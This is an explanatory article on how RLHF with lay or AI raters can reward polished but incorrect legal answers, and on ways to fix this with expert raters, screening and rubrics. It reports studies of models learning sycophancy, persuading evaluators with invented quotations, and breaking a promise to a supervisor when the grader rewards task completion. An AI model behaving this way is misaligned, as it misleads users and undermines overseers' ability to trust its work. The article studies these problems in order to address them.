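With *q* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.2, the correct answer wins with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. Because this is below one half, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher, by the 0.24 points calculated above.

These values are only illustrative. The lay readers in the UK experiments preferred the model's advice only slightly, so 0.7 may be too high for many pairs. The two answers tie when *d* = 1 − 1/(2*q*), which gives these tipping points:

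| Chance of picking the polished answer when the error goes unnoticed (*q*) | Share of errors raters must notice for a tie (*d*) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 1.0 | 50% |

If raters notice more than half of the errors, the correct answer wins however much they like polish.

The example is also an unfavorable case, because the wrong answer is the more polished one. If the correct answer is more polished, it wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76% of the time. A reward model that fits both kinds of pair gives about 0.46 points for being correct and 0.70 for polish. The highest-scoring answer is both polished and correct, so a model that can get the law right gains no reward by getting it wrong. Problems arise when a model can't get the law right, or when the accurate answer is an unwelcome "it depends". If raters notice no errors, being correct adds nothing to the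 score.

### More raters of the same kind

Hiring more raters corrects random mistakes. Suppose every rater sees the error but carelessly clicks on the wrong answer 30% of the time. A majority of nine such raters would choose the correct answer about 90% of the time.

The raters in the worked example make the same mistake because they are all drawn to the same polish. Each chooses the correct answer 44% of the time, a majority of nine does so 36% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 11%. Collecting one vote on each of many more pairs doesn't help either, because it just gives a more precise estimate of the same 44%.

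Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that if stressful working conditions shift raters' judgment in the same direction, averaging their ratings does not remove the bias. They have not yet tested whether such shifts occur, but the statistical point applies to any bias that raters share, even if they work independently. If their mistakes are also correlated, each extra rater adds less information. Checking whether raters agree does not expose the problem, since raters who miss the same error will agree.

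### Errors that training removes and errors it keeps

In the last step, developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × reward)

β measures how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues use the formula to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but it applies to any trait that raises an answer's score.

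Suppose a model answers a hard legal question correctly half the time. Another 45% of its answers contain an error that raters notice 20% of the time, such as a misstated holding. The last 5% contain an error that raters notice 93% of the time, such as an invented case that they look up. With *q* still at 0.7, answers with hidden errors score 0.24 points above the correct answer, and answers with obvious errors score about three points below it.

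| Type of answer | Before training | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 46.5% | 25% |
| Hidden error | 45% | 53.3% | 75% |
| Obvious error | 5% | 0.2% | 0% |

A developer who tracked only invented cases would see them disappear while the share of wrong answers rose from 50% to 75%. The effect is much smaller when the model already makes few legal errors. If it started with 1% hidden errors and no obvious ones, the strongest training pressure in the table would raise the error rate only to about 3%.

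Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, then generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

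Their questions were about general knowledge, not law, but people often put false premises into legal questions too. The researchers suspect, but have not tested, that the tilt is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. For example, a litigant who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up is rating the answer to their own question.

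### Assertive wording and persuasive arguments

The worked example treats *d* and *q* as separate, but polish can also make an error harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers who could not see these instructions marked the errors, and the researchers marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves for comparison.

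The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, yet the crowdworkers reported more. People who rated overall quality also gave much less weight to factual errors than to refusals. Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation, though this doesn't show which influenced the other.

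The models date from 2023, and the researchers' own labels are not a neutral standard. It is still reasonable to expect a similar result in law, where checking a fact takes more work than checking a product description.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of preference training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained one model with a reward model built from the public's votes on chatbot answers, and another with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments. For a programming task, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, to imitate how people check code.

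They then hired 35 people to judge the answers about passages and 10 students to judge the programs. The first group had the passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
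|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, public votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. People caught 53% of the wrong answers before training with the reward from public votes and 30% afterwards, close to the 29% tipping point in the worked example. The comparison is loose because these evaluators judged one answer at a time instead of choosing between two, but the drop suggests that training itself can lower *d*. In one example, the trained model defended a wrong option with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. A made-up court case can persuade a reader in the same way.

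Later work has considerably weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the passages. The language model was given only the beginning of each, which in about 86% to 88% of cases was not enough to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and training could only teach it to make its answers sound right.

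Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on public votes, using the full passages and a newer model and making a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain models in the other two settings. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people.

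Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more wrong answers, even though they had the source. But the study is weak evidence that ordinary preference training produces such persuasive models, because its reward model did not see the source passage. That flaw is relevant to law, since a reward model without the passage is in much the same position as a rater who never opens the cited case. Giving the reward model the source made a large difference.

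*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a different setting. After preference training, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a test called Marketplace, the answers also contained more unverified claims, empty rhetoric, vague wording and paltering (misleading people with true statements). In law, an accurate answer that omits a deadline can mislead in the same way.

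### Votes on answers with citations

The evidence closest to the case of legal citations comes from two websites where people compare answers that include references. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from the general public on chatbots that search the web. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed votes on answers about scientific literature, most of them cast by 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers.

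Both teams added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula. A positive number in the table means answers with more of that feature tended to win.

| Feature | General public | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | +0.209 | +0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | +0.285 | +0.155 |
| Citations that do not support the claim | +0.273 | −0.154 |

The last row covers only irrelevant citations for the public, but for the researchers it also includes citations that contradict the claim. An irrelevant citation made the public favor an answer almost as much as a supporting one did, while it counted against the answer among the researchers. A reward model trained on the public's votes would learn to favor answers with citations, but would learn very little about whether those citations support the claim.

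The difference may not be due to expertise alone, since the two sites had different questions and models. The results are also correlations. Miroyan and colleagues used language models to check which citations supported the claims, and did so for only about 800 conversations.

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the researchers' votes, controlling for the length and content of the answers. The researchers, who could open the cited sources, slightly preferred answers with fewer citations but a wider range of sources. Hou and colleagues then gave the same pairs of answers to four AI judges without the sources, as developers often do when they replace human raters with models. All four, unable to check the citations, favoured a wide range of them more strongly than the researchers did.

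AI judges also disagree with experts more generally. The best judge Zhao and colleagues tested picked the researchers' preferred answer 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing lay raters with a model that cannot open the cited case may therefore only change which errors are missed.

### Models that side with their grader

In all these examples, a model can learn to please raters without knowing who they are. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied models that take account of what they have learned about their grader, the automated process that scores their work.

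The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of every version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish a programming task only by breaking that promise.

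| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which models could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. On questions of programming style, the late versions also followed the grader more than the early ones did on average, though the evidence was mixed on some tasks.

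The experiments used unfinished models and automated graders, so the percentages don't describe how released chatbots treat human raters. Applying the results to law requires a further inference. A model that had learned that its graders look up case names but never read the opinions could make sure its cases exist and still be careless about what they held. None of the experiments tested this, but the possibility is a reason to worry about partial checks as well as inattentive raters.

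### When training rewards correctness directly

Developers can also train models on answers that a program checks, or on scoring guides written by experts, instead of relying on raters' impressions. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness rather than predicted human approval, their models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The same should hold in law wherever a check measures the right thing.

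Raters can also catch more errors by looking things up. In the worked example, raising *d* from 0.2 to 0.4 lifts the correct answer's chance of winning from 44% to 58%, so the reward model learns to favor the correct answer instead of the wrong one. That increase seems achievable for many errors, because a reader could find most of the mistakes that Magesh and colleagues printed just by opening a source. Checking sources would do little to reveal a missing deadline or a controlling case that neither answer mentions.

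An automatic check that cited cases exist would penalise an answer that cites *Varghese*, the invented decision in *Mata*. But if both answers cite real cases, both pass, and the polished wrong answer keeps its lead of 0.24 points. To remove that lead, the check has to compare each answer's claims about a case with the court's opinion.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making an unwanted trait more common. In the worked example, it would be 0.24 points for each answer with the error. Applying the penalty still requires a way to detect the error, and they warn that a model can learn to exploit a detector's mistakes. For misstated holdings, the models that Demir and Canbaz tested with the full opinion could be a starting point for a detector.

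Developers can also give some of the raters' choices more weight than others. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how each training pair affects a reward model's performance on test questions, then reweights the pairs to reduce the model's reliance on surface cues. For law, someone who can tell which answer is legally correct would first have to write test pairs in which the plainer answer is correct.

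The best new models have almost stopped inventing Thai statutes. That improvement fits both this more hopeful account and the example with hidden and obvious errors, so it cannot show whether misstated holdings are becoming rarer too. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same pairs of legal answers, one with lay raters' choices and the other with lawyers' choices, and have other lawyers count the errors that remain.

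## Deciding which legal answers need a lawyer as rater

Lawyers are expensive, and many comparisons between two legal answers don't need one. A non-lawyer can tell which answer is easier to follow and, with a database, whether a cited case exists. Asking raters only which answer is better mixes these judgments with others that non-lawyers often get wrong. If a developer asks for each judgment separately, it can pay lawyers for only the ones that require legal training.

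### Splitting the judgment

| Part | What the rater decides | Who can judge it | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Would the person who asked know what to do next? | People like those who ask | The question and the answer |
| Real citations | Do the cases, statutes and quotations exist? | A non-lawyer, with or without software | A legal database |
| Correct law | Do the sources support the answer, and are they binding and still good law? | A non-lawyer for plain contradictions, a lawyer for the rest | The full opinions and a citator |
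| Completeness | Is a deadline, exception or leading case missing? | A lawyer who knows the field | Time to research the question independently |

Choi and colleagues divided the work similarly in their Japanese bar exam study. Seven experts from a law faculty each graded the essays in one subject, and a law graduate checked the citations. The experts could concentrate on the legal analysis, though some still commented on invented sources.

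If the developer simply adds up the scores for each part, an answer that states the wrong rule can make up the lost points by being clear and friendly. In the Polish appeal board exam described in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, candidates need at least 50 points out of 100 on the written judgment, but a "cardinal error" fails them whatever their total. A developer could similarly use clarity to choose between two answers only when both have passed the legal check.

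Raters also need a way to reject both answers. If both omit a two-year deadline, choosing the clearer one doesn't train the reward model to favor answers that mention it.

### Sources, time and the right lawyer

Non-lawyers can judge more legal answers when they have the right documents. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used questions that people had sent to the South Korean government about fire-safety rules. Two of the researchers independently marked GPT-4o's answers as correct or incorrect, using the fire agency's official replies and the relevant regulations. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.88. The researchers concluded that this kind of marking was reliable "even without specialized legal expertise".

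The researchers did not test how well they would have done without the documents, and two people can agree on the same mistake. An official reply also shows the rater what the answer should contain, which is the hardest part to work out. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no official reply.

Raters also need enough time to check an answer. Many participants in the first UK experiment spent less than 45 seconds on each case. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a model's work. They reviewed whole documents, often with supporting files, so a short legal answer should take less time. But a lawyer who earns a flat fee per pair has a financial reason not to open the cases.

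A law degree does not qualify someone to rate every legal answer. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), Scale AI's collection of professional questions, limited contributors to topics that matched their expertise. It also encouraged them to indicate the jurisdiction in the question, partly to make grading less subjective. An American injury lawyer could have caught the wrong section number in GPT-4o's answer about a demolition in England, but would probably not have questioned the word "consent". Lawyers from other fields can still help by reading opinions and tracing rules to their origins.

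### How far lawyers agree

Even well-matched lawyers disagree, so a developer should have a second lawyer rate a sample of the pairs without seeing the first lawyer's choices. In the LEGALSCOPE study by Han and colleagues, two practising Chinese lawyers scored the same 280 answers about real cases on a scale of 0 to 4. Neither lawyer had helped build the test, and neither saw the other's scores or the models' names.

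Han and colleagues measured agreement between lawyers with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The kappa was 0.68 for the relevance of the legal sources, 0.56 for the quality of the argument, and 0.56 for following the instructions and facts. The lawyers agreed well beyond chance, but one lawyer's score does not reliably predict another's. The 280 answers came from only ten prompts, so a few unusual prompts could have changed these figures.

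Other experts show similar levels of agreement. Akyürek and colleagues found a kappa of 0.59 when two experts in law or finance checked whether answers met specific criteria. In GDPval, experts who compared the same pieces of work agreed 71% of the time. When other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, they favored GPT-5 in about 23% of their ratings.

Raters can agree on most answers and still have a low kappa. Suppose two lawyers each approve 95 answers out of 100 but reject a different five. They agree on 90 answers, but they would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so their kappa is slightly below zero. If each approved half of the answers, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

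In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two experts gave nearly all of a model's summaries top marks for legal language, and their ratings matched exactly on 89% of them. The study warns that kappa is unstable when most items get the same rating. A developer should therefore look at both raw agreement and kappa for each part of the judgment.

### Settling disagreements

Some disagreements between lawyers are better settled by checking the evidence than by adding a third vote. If two lawyers differ over what a court held, they should read the opinion. If one has found a deadline that the other missed, she should be able to show it to the other, because in a vote she could be outvoted even though she is right.

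Some disagreements between lawyers have no right answer, for example when courts are divided or the limits of a holding are arguable. The developer can record the pair of answers as a tie, so that the reward model learns to score them equally. If the lawyers differ only over tone, the people who will use the answer should choose.

To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to know why each lawyer made her choice. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts for detailed reasons for their rankings. For a legal answer, a one-line reason with a page reference would often be enough.

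### A cost example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of answers, and in 300 of them, which answer is better depends on a legal error. Non-lawyers cost $5 a pair and pick the better answer in 44% of those 300, the figure from the worked example of preference training. Lawyers cost $60 a pair and pick the better answer in 85%. Both groups pick correctly in 90% of the other 700 pairs.

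The developer could also have non-lawyers rate every pair and use a screen to select pairs for lawyers to rate, with the lawyers' choices replacing the non-lawyers'. Suppose the screen selects 240 of the 300 pairs with a decisive legal error and 210 of the other pairs.

| Who rates | Correct labels, all 1,000 pairs | Correct labels, the 300 pairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lawyers only | 762 | 132 | $5,000 |
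| Lawyers only | 885 | 255 | $60,000 |
| Non-lawyers, with lawyers on the 450 screened pairs | about 860 | about 230 | $32,000 |

The non-lawyers' labels are 76% correct overall, but 168 of their labels on the 300 pairs that matter most are wrong. With the screen, about 77% of the labels on those pairs are correct.

The screened design adds about 98 correct labels for $27,000, or roughly $274 each. Having lawyers rate everything adds only about 25 more for another $28,000, or more than $1,100 each. Without the screen, sending lawyers 450 pairs chosen at random would give only about 817 correct labels.

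The screen could flag pairs whose answers give different deadlines or outcomes, or in which a citation fails a check. Finding 80% of the errors, with just over half of the flags correct, is within the range that Liu and colleagues measured for citation-checking software. But that software checks for faulty citations, and this screen would also have to catch answers that leave out relevant law.

The 60 pairs that the screen misses may also contain similar errors. If most of them involve missing deadlines, the non-lawyers' choices still decide what the reward model learns about deadlines. Lawyers should therefore rate a random sample of the unflagged pairs. A sample of 55 would cost $3,300 and contain about six of the missed errors. That is enough to show that the screen misses some errors, but it would give only a rough estimate of the total, from about 20 to 120.

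The invented 85% for lawyers is plausible. If two lawyers each chose correctly 85% of the time and made independent mistakes, they would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs, close to the 71% agreement between GDPval's experts.

Having a second lawyer rate all 450 screened pairs, with a third to break ties, would add about 37 correct labels for about $33,000. This estimate assumes that the lawyers' mistakes are independent, but two lawyers from the same field may well overlook the same exception. At these prices, second ratings are more useful for checking quality on a sample than for correcting every label.

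### The same example with advertised pay

Pay for this work varies widely. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to help train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, platforms' median advertised rates for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI on 4 December 2026.

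At $400 an hour, the invented $60 pays for nine minutes of a lawyer's time. The lawyers in the Vals AI study took about 23 minutes to answer a research question. The next table uses that as the assumed time for a lawyer to rate a pair, and keeps the invented $5 for non-lawyers.

| Lawyer's hourly pay | Pay per pair | Lawyers only | Non-lawyers, with lawyers on 450 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | $9.20 | $9,200 | $9,140 |
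| $300 | $115 | $115,000 | $56,750 |
| $400 | $153 | $153,000 | $74,000 |

At $24 an hour, screening saves almost nothing, so the developer might as well have lawyers rate everything. But that rate covers medicine and finance as well as law, and it may not attract a lawyer who knows the relevant field. At the higher rates, screening cuts the cost by about half. The table excludes any platform fees on top of the pay.

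Patwardhan and colleagues put the average cost of an expert review at $86, or about $47 an hour. They calculated this from median wages across all the occupations and note that it probably understates the cost of such experienced reviewers.

### AI models as judges

A language model can grade answers far more cheaply than a lawyer, but its reliability depends heavily on the task. In the Polish study, GPT-4o and the appeal board exam's own committee graded the same three judgments, which other models had written for the exam. GPT-4o had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

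| Model that wrote the judgment | Total from committee (of 100) | Total from GPT-4o (of 100) | Legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three judgments, but GPT-4o would have passed them. Their marks were much closer on language, where GPT-4o gave each judgment 8 out of 10 and the committee gave 7, 7 and 3. GPT-4o also gave the worst judgment nearly the same marks as the best. Three judgments and one older model can't establish a general error rate, but GPT-4o made the mistake that developers worry lay raters will make, which is to reward legal writing that looks right.

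Han and colleagues tested a newer judge, based on GPT-5.5. On exam questions with reference answers, its scores correlated at 0.91 with those of human reviewers. On the 280 answers about real cases, its scores correlated at only 0.31 with the two lawyers' average score. The correlation rose to 0.70 when the researchers compared average scores for whole models. An AI judge may therefore be good enough to compare models but too unreliable to label individual pairs for training.

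The AI judge's scores also varied widely with the wording of its instructions. On the same 200 answers, its average score was 76.8 with an initial checklist, 56.3 with stricter instructions and 71.3 with the final version. One lawyer's average for those answers was 75.5.

The judge may also have been biased toward its own family of models. It gave GPT-5.5 on its high setting 92.8 for real cases, the highest score of any model, while the lawyers gave that model 77.9 and ranked several others above it. The comparison is rough because the lawyers scored ten prompts and the judge scored 276.

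The Korean study is more encouraging. Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers with the fire agency's official replies, and it agreed with the human raters 88.3% of the time. The results for 1,000 answers would look like this:

| GPT-4o's verdict | Humans said correct | Humans said incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 612 | 9 |
| Incorrect | 108 | 271 |

When GPT-4o accepted an answer, the humans nearly always agreed. Its rejections were less reliable, partly because it marked answers down for giving more detail than a short official reply. A developer with similar questions could accept the passes and have people review only the rejections, which would cut the human work by more than 60% but still require official replies. The human raters had no specialist legal training, so the 88.3% does not measure agreement with lawyers.

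AI judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European human rights cases, three AI judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did when rating how comprehensive an answer was. But each AI judge's scores correlated only weakly with the humans' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The humans' exact scores were inconsistent, which limits how high these correlations could be.

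Combining model judges can still help in some settings. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark based on German public law exams, cites a study in which pooling three models' grades improved agreement with expert marks, measured by weighted kappa, by up to 0.15 over the best single model. The models had the full grading materials.

*AppellateGen* (2026) compared an AI judge with four legal experts on 50 appeal cases. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.77 for verdict consistency, 0.63 for how the answer applied the law, and 0.45 for consistency with the facts. The study presents this as evidence that automated grading is reliable, but the lower correlations seem too weak to justify using the judge alone on individual answers.

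AI judges seem to do best when the task resembles checking an answer against specific points. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with each other, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

### Grading rubrics written by lawyers

Lawyers can also write down in advance what a good answer must contain. Akyürek and colleagues used this approach for PRBench, which has 500 legal tasks and 9,092 legal grading criteria. Everyone who contributed to the legal part had a law degree. A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and independent experts then judged 93.9% of the criteria in law and finance to be valid.

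Each task has between 10 and 30 criteria, and a grader decides only whether the answer meets each one. Every criterion has a weight from −10 to 10, excluding zero, with negative weights for errors. The score is

(sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a passenger in Roberto Mata's position asks about suing an airline. A hypothetical rubric gives 10 points for stating the two-year time limit, 8 for naming the Montreal Convention and 3 for explaining which records to keep, and deducts 9 for citing a nonexistent case. An answer that names the treaty and explains the records but omits the time limit scores 11/21, or 0.52, while one that gives the time limit and the treaty but omits the records scores 18/21, or 0.86.

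The rubric lets a non-lawyer check whether an answer mentions the two-year time limit without already knowing that the limit exists. The lawyer also has to write it only once, since the same rubric works for every answer to the question. If writing it took two hours at $300 an hour, it would cost about as much as having a lawyer rate five pairs of answers at 23 minutes each.

Specific criteria also make AI judges more useful. On 101 PRBench tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 each agreed with the experts at a kappa of about 0.60, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.59. But the criteria have to be good. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a test in which replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27%.

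PRBench and GDPval test finished models, so they don't show how much developers rely on lawyers during training. Akyürek and colleagues note that researchers are also exploring rubrics as a source of rewards in training. A rubric's weaknesses matter more when it is used this way.

One weakness of a weighted total is that it can rank an invalid answer above a sound one. In PRBench, a criterion worth −8 to −10 describes an error that makes the answer fundamentally invalid. If a rubric has 100 positive points, an answer that earns 85 of them and makes a −10 error scores 0.75, while a sound but less detailed answer that earns 70 scores 0.70. A rule like the Polish exam's, under which one cardinal error means failure, would reverse that ranking.

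A rubric also can't penalise a false statement that the rubric's author didn't foresee. A model in training could learn to meet every criterion and still misstate a case that the rubric doesn't mention, so lawyers should read some of the highest-scoring answers in full.

The law can change too. A rubric written in 2021 that rewarded answers for giving the "undue burden" test would have kept rewarding them after the Supreme Court overruled *Casey*, until a lawyer revised it.
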